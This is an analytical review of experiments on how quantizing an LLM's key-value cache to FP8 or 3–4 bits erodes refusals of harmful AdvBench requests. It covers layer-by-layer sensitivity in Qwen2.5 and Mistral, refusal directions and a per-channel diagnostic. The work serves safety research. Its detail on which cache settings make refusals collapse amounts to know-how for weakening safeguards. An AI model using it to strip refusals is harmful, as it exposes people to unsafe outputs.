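In Zhang's vLLM tests, an FP8 cache left both Qwen models almost unable to solve maths problems. In the refusal tests, however, the 1.5B model still refused 92 of 100 AdvBench prompts and answered 58% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the 7B model refused 93 of 100 prompts. These refusal rates are surprising if FP8 damages the models, and a model whose attention had completely failed would not produce such results.

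Part of the explanation may be that maths solutions are much longer, which gives errors more chances to matter. The attention kernels may also have differed. Zhang's tests ran full FP8 attention on Hopper data-centre GPUs. An RTX 3090, from the older Ampere generation, can't do that, so vLLM must have converted the cache back to 16 bits before computing attention. The RTX 3090 run shows that Ampere GPUs can use an FP8 cache, although Kadadekar writes that they can't. The laptop's RTX 4080 has FP8 units, but Kadadekar's configuration doesn't specify an attention kernel.

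Neither study reports whether prefill used the original keys and values or the FP8-rounded ones. If prefill used the originals on either consumer GPU, many refusals would have begun normally, and the test on that GPU would underestimate how many refusals are lost on a Hopper server, where rounding can change the first token.

Running the same prompts on an H100 with vLLM's default FP8 settings would test this directly. No published refusal test appears to have used that setup, though it is closer to a commercial deployment than a laptop is. Until then, the 6 to 7% figure is best taken as a result for consumer GPUs.

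### Newer models and live services

There also appears to be no published test of refusals with an FP8 cache on a model above 7 billion parameters, or on one released since 2024. Zhang's evaluation includes models with up to 32 billion parameters but does not cover refusals.

In Rane's experiment with an FP8 cache, the more recent Qwen3-4B gained and lost almost the same number of correct answers, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly twice as many as it gained. The newer model may therefore not share the older one's weakness, but this evidence is indirect because Rane sent it no harmful prompts.

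Both refusal studies ran their own servers, so neither measured a commercial service. Their tests also did not reproduce some conditions of a busy service. Kadadekar never sent more than eight requests at once. In Zhang's load test of Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a Hopper GPU, the FP8 cache was 97% full at 1.25 requests per second. At 1.35 and above, it filled completely, and vLLM interrupted running requests 628 to 1,513 times per run to make room.

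The closest test to live traffic used a 16-bit model and no FP8 cache. Kadadekar collected 14,250 answers while varying which other requests the server was processing at the same time. Safety scores did not change on average, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 points. Answers rarely flipped between safe and unsafe, but 28 of the 31 flips were towards unsafe. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch, so the cause of the flips is uncertain.

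Outside researchers could measure a commercial service's refusal rate, but they could not attribute a change in it to the cache. Doing so would require two runs that differ only in the cache format, and only the provider can switch the format while keeping the model, system prompt and any safety filters the same.

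## Experiments on how cache error could end a refusal

There are at least five possible reasons why Qwen2.5 models stopped refusing some requests with an FP8 cache. Rounding may disturb a small part of the model's internal state that refusals depend on. It may change the first few words of the answer, which often determine the rest. It may affect only requests that the model was already close to answering. It may shift attention away from the instructions. Or it may damage the model so broadly that refusals fail along with its other abilities.

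Xu and colleagues tested some of these explanations by rounding single layers, groups of channels, or only the keys or values. They used 3-bit and 4-bit integers, not FP8, on open-weight models from 2023 to early 2025. For Qwen2.5-7B, which lost the most refusals at 4 bits, general damage explains their results better than a weakness specific to refusals.

### What earlier research found about refusals

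*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) linked refusal to one direction, a fixed combination of the numbers in a token's internal vector. According to *Minionese* (2026), removing the vector's component along this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

According to the same summary, later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although the directions share a common core. A small error in the right place could end refusals if they depended on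 a single direction, but an error in one of several directions might matter less.

A second line of research concerns the first few tokens of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi and colleagues (2025), found that nearly all of the change safety training makes to a model's predictions is in those tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in which, if a text tends to continue the way it began, the training signal is concentrated on the early tokens and barely changes predictions for later ones.

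This pattern depends on how the model was trained. The method in *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the change over the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signal of harm persists while it writes, but shows clearly only at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. A cache error that changes the opening words may therefore leave that signal intact.

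### Rounding one layer at a time

Xu and colleagues rounded the keys and values of one layer to 3 bits, left all other layers in 16 bits, and counted lost refusals. They used a single scale for the whole layer, which is harsher than the per-token scales in their main tests. They first used their own 63 prompts, which include jailbreaks and requests for private data, and repeated the scan on AdvBench for five models. The counts of layers above 10% on AdvBench below follow from their layer-by-layer results:

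| Model | Most sensitive layer, own prompts | Flip rate there | Layers above 10% | Same layer's flip rate, AdvBench | Layers above 10%, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | 8 of 28 | 82.9% | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | 12 of 32 | 22.3% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 33.3% | 5 of 30 | 17.6% | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | 33 of 48 | 3.6% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 19.6% | 3 of 32 | 3.1% | 0 |

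In Qwen, rounding only the first layer (layer 0) caused most of the damage on both sets of prompts. Xu and colleagues describe safety as concentrated in a few layers in models like Qwen and spread over many in models like Yi.

The Yi result is a weak basis for that distinction. Yi refused only 34 of the 63 prompts at 16 bits, so a layer passed 10% if rounding it flipped just four refusals. On AdvBench, where Yi refused 478 prompts, no layer passed 6%. The 33 sensitive layers may mostly reflect requests that Yi barely refused even at 16 bits. Mistral shows something similar, since rounding even its least sensitive layer flipped 12 of its 328 AdvBench refusals.

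The scan's results also depend on the rounding method. Rounding the cache in Qwen's last layer eliminated 56.3% of AdvBench refusals with one scale for the whole layer and none with a scale per token. Layer 0 failed with both methods.

Layer 0 probably contains nothing specific to refusals. Its keys and values are computed from each token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token, before any attention takes place, so they can reflect the individual token but not the meaning of the whole request. But every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so an error there can affect everything the model does.

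### Keeping the first layers in 16 bits

The reverse experiment rounds the whole cache to 4 bits except for chosen layers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 515 AdvBench prompts it refused at 16 bits:

| Layers kept in 16 bits | Refusals lost | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 90.3% |
| 0 | 28 | 5.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 10 | 1.9% |
| 0 to 2 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 0 to 3 | 30 | 5.8% |
| 0 to 4 | 6 | 1.2% |

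Protecting layer 0 alone restored 437 of the 465 lost refusals, whereas protecting layers 5 and 22, chosen by an attention-based ranking, left the flip rate at 88.9%.

Protecting a fourth layer made the result worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a rounded layer works badly when it receives clean input from the previous layer. They did not test this, and it is not obvious why it would be true, since Qwen's developers did not train the model with a 4-bit cache.

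Protecting two of the 28 layers by keeping them in 16-bit would enlarge a 4-bit cache by about 21%, because a 16-bit layer takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit one. Xu and colleagues give the increase as 7%, but that is the share of layers protected. The same protection would enlarge an FP8 cache by 7%.

In Mistral-7B, no small set of layers had this effect. Protecting layer 3 reduced the lost refusals from 50 to 34, and protecting the first six layers reduced them only to 43. Giving every group of 64 channels its own scale, which Xu and colleagues call Group-64, reduced them to 24. Group-64 barely helped in Qwen, leaving a flip rate of 88.2%.

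### Keys, values and attention

Xu and colleagues also rounded only the keys or only the values, in every layer. These are the AdvBench refusals lost at 4 bits:

| Model | Refused at 16 bits | Lost, keys only | Lost, values only | Lost, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 515 | 475 | 3 | 465 |
| Mistral-7B | 328 | 38 | 29 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 376 | 41 | 29 | 47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 478 | 23 | 9 | 26 |
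| DeepSeek-7B | 488 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 504 | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 515 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 510 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that the keys account for 76–102% of the damage in eight of the nine models, all but Phi. The counts support this for at most seven. Mistral-Small lost no refusals when both keys and values were rounded, so there is no damage to attribute to the keys, and Gemma's 100% is based on a single prompt.

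The percentages for keys and values also don't add up to 100%. In Mistral-7B, keys alone caused 76% as many flips as both together and values alone caused 58% as many, for a sum of 134%. In DeepSeek-7B at 3 bits, keys alone flipped 133 refusals and values alone flipped 23, fewer in total than the 252 flipped by both together.

Keys affect the output only through the attention weights, so nearly all the damage in Qwen must come from attention going to the wrong tokens. This supports the broad idea that rounding shifts attention, but does not show that attention moved away from the instructions in particular. Xu and colleagues did not report how much attention the request or a system prompt received before and after rounding.

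The result does not show that refusals are stored in keys, because the mean squared error of the keys was 4 to 87 times that of the values at the same number of bits. A fairer comparison would give both the same relative error.

### Where the answers diverge

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, the flipped answers should differ from the originals early on. Xu and colleagues checked this for the 4-bit cache. All 465 of Qwen's flipped answers differed from the 16-bit answers at the first token. Of Mistral's 50, 4 first differed at token 1, 37 at tokens 2 to 10, and 9 at tokens 11 to 31.

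Both results fit the research on early tokens, but the test has no control group. Xu and colleagues report the positions only for refusals that flipped. If Qwen's first token also changed when it kept refusing, or when the question was harmless, the early difference would be weak evidence about refusals. Qwen's perplexity at 4 bits is so high that its opening words probably changed on many kinds of prompt.

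Running Qwen with unrounded keys and values during prefill preserves the first token it generates from a fresh prompt. The test would show whether an intact first token is enough for Qwen to still refuse.

### Error along the refusal direction

To connect cache errors with research on refusal directions, Xu and colleagues estimated such a direction for Qwen at layer 0 and for Mistral at layer 3. They took the difference between each model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, using 50 pairs, then measured how much of the 3-bit rounding error lay along it. The figure was 7.50 for Qwen and 0.91 for Mistral, a ratio of 8.2.

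Most of this gap exists because Qwen's error was larger overall, with a length of 131.7 compared with Mistral's 29.2. The part along the refusal direction was 5.7% of the total length in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral. A random direction would account for roughly 1 to 4%, depending on how many dimensions the vectors have. Xu and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions.

Xu and colleagues also do not explain how they projected the error in a key onto the direction. The direction comes from the model's main internal vector, which has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, while a key in one layer has only 512 across all its heads. The measurement therefore adds little to the finding that Qwen's layer 0 has very large rounding errors.

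### The signal-to-noise argument

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why refusals might fail while perplexity looks normal. Let h be an internal vector with d coordinates, and suppose rounding adds independent noise with variance σ² in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector is

SNR = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

If refusals depend on r directions, and h_S is the part of h that lies along them, the ratio for that part is

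SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the noise:

α = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d)

α is the signal per refusal direction divided by the average signal per direction. Suppose the average is 1, the refusal direction has 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.001 per direction. The whole vector then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, but the refusal direction has a ratio of only 10. If α were above 1, refusals would be better protected than the average feature, so having few directions makes refusals fragile only if their signal is also weak.

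The paper's abstract states that refusal features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the whole vector, but Xu and colleagues did not measure α. They say a value between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the gap they saw between perplexity and refusals. That gap cannot also be evidence for the value. They had estimated refusal directions for two models and could have calculated α from the same data.

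The assumption that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction is also doubtful, because rounding errors in a model like Qwen are far larger in some channels than in others.

### Refusals near the boundary

A second argument treats refusal as a score with a threshold. The margin m is how far a prompt's score lies above the threshold, and rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the score. The chance that a refusal flips is then

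P(flip) = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A refusal with a margin of twice the noise flips 2.3% of the time. If the noise doubles, which is roughly what removing one bit does, it flips 15.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues use this to explain sudden collapses. If most prompts have similar margins, many refusals can fail at about the same bit-width.

This model describes Mistral-7B fairly well. Noise that can push the score in either direction should also turn some answers into refusals, and at 4 bits Mistral gained almost as many refusals as it lost. A system prompt that made Mistral refuse nearly everything also removed nearly all the flips, as expected if the prompt increased the margins.

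But the noise model cannot explain the loss of most refusals. As long as the margin is positive, the chance of a flip at any one token is below 50%, however large the noise. Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, and Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% at 2 bits. Something must have pushed these models' answers consistently away from refusing, or broken them altogether. Several chances to flip over successive tokens could raise the overall chance above 50%, but Qwen's flipped answers had already changed at the first token.

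The boundary explanation is easy to test. A researcher could measure how much more likely the model is to refuse each prompt than to answer it with a 16-bit cache, then check whether the prompts with the smallest differences are the ones it answers with an FP8 cache.

### The channel bound

Xu and colleagues also developed a formula to predict when finer scales will protect refusals. It starts from a uniform integer grid. If the widest channel in a layer covers a range R, and all channels share one scale, b bits give a step of R/(2ᵇ − 1). Spreading the rounding errors evenly over one step gives each number a mean squared error of

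R² / (12(2ᵇ − 1)²)

With a separate scale, a channel c with range R_c has R_c² in place of R². The errors of the refusal channels therefore shrink by a fraction

1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

Separate scales remove 99.75% of the squared error if the widest channel has a range of 200 and the refusal channels have a range of 10, but only 19% if the refusal channels have a range of 180.

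At 3 bits, the formula overstates the error in the first case. The shared step would be 28.6, so every number between −5 and 5 would round to zero, and the error would be only as large as the number itself. Separate scales would still remove about 98% of that error.

Xu and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of what happens when a model's refusals depend on the outlier channels. In the method section, they write that a shared scale already represents these channels well, so finer scales do not help. In the conclusion, they write that the shared scale crushes them. The formula supports the first account, but that account does not explain why such a model would lose refusals.

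In Qwen's layer 0, rounding all channels to 3 bits flipped 82.9% of refusals on AdvBench. Rounding all but the largest 5% flipped 75.1%, rounding only the largest 5% flipped 16.1%, and rounding only the smaller half flipped none. The last result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals depend on unusually weak signals if the smaller channels kept the scale of the whole layer, because rounding would then have erased most of their content. If they had their own finer scale, rounding would hardly have changed them.

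### The per-channel diagnostic

The practical version of the formula uses flips instead of squared errors. An operator first finds the most sensitive layer, rounds it to 3 bits with a shared scale and then with a scale per channel, and calculates

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

In Qwen2.5-7B, separate scales reduced the flips on the paper's own prompts from 68.8% to 31.2%, a Per-Channel Reduction (PCR) of 54.5%. The rules recommend keeping the sensitive layers in 16 bits if PCR is below 30%, and using Group-64 alone if PCR is above 70% and few layers are sensitive. If PCR is between 30% and 70%, or many layers are sensitive, the rules recommend combining the two methods.

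The method worked well on some models. Gemma-2-9B had a PCR of 100%, and Group-64 reduced its 2-bit flip rate from 92.0% to 2.7%. OLMo-2-7B, which Xu and colleagues had not used to develop the method, also had a PCR of 100%. On 200 AdvBench prompts, Group-64 reduced its flip rate from 58.0% to zero.

The score is much worse at predicting how much a better method will help. Xu and colleagues compared simple per-token rounding with KIVI's per-channel key scales at 2 bits:

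| Model | PCR | Flip rate, per-token | Flip rate, KIVI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91.8% | 2.9% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 85.3% | 66.4% | 22.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 80.2% | 46.3% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 1.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 17.6% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 98.0% | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 22.5% |
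| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 83.1% | 47.5% | 42.8% |

DeepSeek has the second-highest score and the smallest improvement. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between PCR and the reduction is only about 0.14. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PCR predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. But every model scored at least 50%, so PCR always predicted that finer scales would help. A rule that ignored PCR and always recommended finer scales would have been right just as often. The branch of the rules for scores below 30% remains untested.

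Group-64 also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, increasing its lost refusals from 24 to 35 out of 51 in the test on Xu and colleagues' own prompts. They attribute this to sensitivity spread over many layers, but by their own count only 3 of the model's 32 layers were sensitive.

For Qwen, the recommendation depends on which prompts the operator uses. The estimates range from 51.5% to 74.2%, with the highest coming from the full AdvBench set. With only two sensitive layers there, the rules would recommend Group-64 alone, which left 88.2% of refusals flipped at 4 bits. Trying different combinations led to the fix that worked, which was to keep layers 0 and 1 in 16 bits.

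Xu and colleagues' strongest evidence that PCR measures something real comes from rotating keys and values before rounding, which spreads outliers over many channels. At 2 bits, rotation reduced Gemma's flip rate from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%. They take this contrast as support for their account because Qwen had the lowest PCR of the four models in this test. However, Qwen's output at 2 bits is so badly damaged that its refusal labels may not mean much.

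### Why the bound does not apply to FP8

The channel bound assumes equal quantization steps across the whole range, as in integer formats. In FP8, the steps between small values stay small even when an outlier shares their scale.

Within the normal range of E4M3, giving each channel its own scale barely changes the rounding errors, so the FP8 counterpart of the bound is close to zero for every channel. A PCR near zero in an FP8 test would therefore not show whether refusals depend on outlier channels. Group-64 should not help much either, except by preventing clipping or preserving very small values.

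FP8 should preserve refusals if they depend on small channels that integer rounding erases, but it could still break them if they depend on attention working properly in a layer with very large keys. The losses in Qwen2.5 models with FP8 fit the second possibility better. No one appears to have published an experiment that rounds the cache to FP8 in individual layers and counts refusals.

### Whether the damage is specific to refusals

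At 4 bits with simple rounding, Qwen2.5-7B failed at almost everything that researchers tested:

| Test | 16-bit cache | 4-bit cache | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests refused | 99.0% | 10.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| IFEval prompts with every instruction followed | 69.5% | 16.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| Multiple-choice questions, average of three tests | 71.7% | 34.7% | Swain and colleagues |
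| GSM8K maths problems | 72–83% | 0–0.15% | Li and colleagues, cited by Zhang |

The multiple-choice scores were at or near chance. On PIQA, where each question has two options, the model scored 50.5%. It had lost much of its general ability as well as its refusals.

Zhang also traced the general failure with FP8 to layer 0. An FP8 cache raised the perplexity of the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 6.31 to 78.2, and keeping layer 0 in BF16 lowered it to 6.59. The base model did not have the post-training that produces refusals in the instruction-following version, so the weakness in layer 0 exists without that training. This weakness is consistent with the large key biases that Liu and colleagues found in models built on Qwen.

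Keeping layer 0 in BF16 makes little difference in a model without those biases. DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model, built on Llama, solved 68.4% of maths problems in BF16, 67.0% with an FP8 cache and 68.8% with an FP8 cache that kept only layer 0 in BF16. These differences are within the variation between runs.

The base-model result also weakens a broader claim by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, they argue that post-training, not architecture, determines where a model falls on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusals, but Qwen's sensitive layer was already there before post-training. Their eleven models also differ in both post-training and architecture, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

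Some cache errors may harm refusals less than other abilities. With a 4-bit KIVI cache, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 86% of AdvBench prompts in Xu and colleagues' test, but solved only 0.3–1.8% of GSM8K problems in Li and colleagues' test. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups used different software and KIVI did not cause a collapse in Zhang's runs.

General damage does not explain every lost refusal. Mistral-7B kept a nearly normal perplexity at 4 bits, and its flips fit the boundary explanation better. Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits is the best candidate for a weakness specific to refusals, because it lost clearly more refusals than it gained, with little change in perplexity. But Yi had already refused most of the prompts before quantization, so errors that pushed equally toward refusal and compliance could produce the same imbalance.

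### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Zhang measured maths and perplexity with layer 0 protected, and Xu and colleagues measured refusals. The most useful test would combine the two approaches. A researcher could run Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in vLLM with a BF16 cache, an FP8 cache, and an FP8 cache with layer 0 in BF16, and give all three configurations the same harmful requests, safe requests that resemble them, and maths problems. vLLM's option to skip layers when quantizing the cache makes this easy to set up.

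If protecting layer 0 restored every ability at once, general damage would be the simpler explanation, but refusals could still be unusually sensitive to that damage. To check, the researcher could round layer 0 at several levels of precision and compare how quickly each ability declines. If refusals have a specific weakness, the model should stop refusing at a level of precision where it can still do maths and follow instructions. If maths fails first, as the FP8 results on Qwen suggest, general damage remains the better explanation.

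A more direct test of the refusal direction would remove only the rounding error along it and check whether the refusals return. As a control, the researcher would remove the same amount of error along random directions. If the refusals returned only after the first correction, error along the refusal direction would be what had ended them.

To test the attention explanation, the researcher would measure attention from the first answer token to the system prompt, the request and the text around them, with and without rounding. The researcher would also need to take the same measurements on harmless prompts, because a faulty layer 0 could scatter attention on every prompt.
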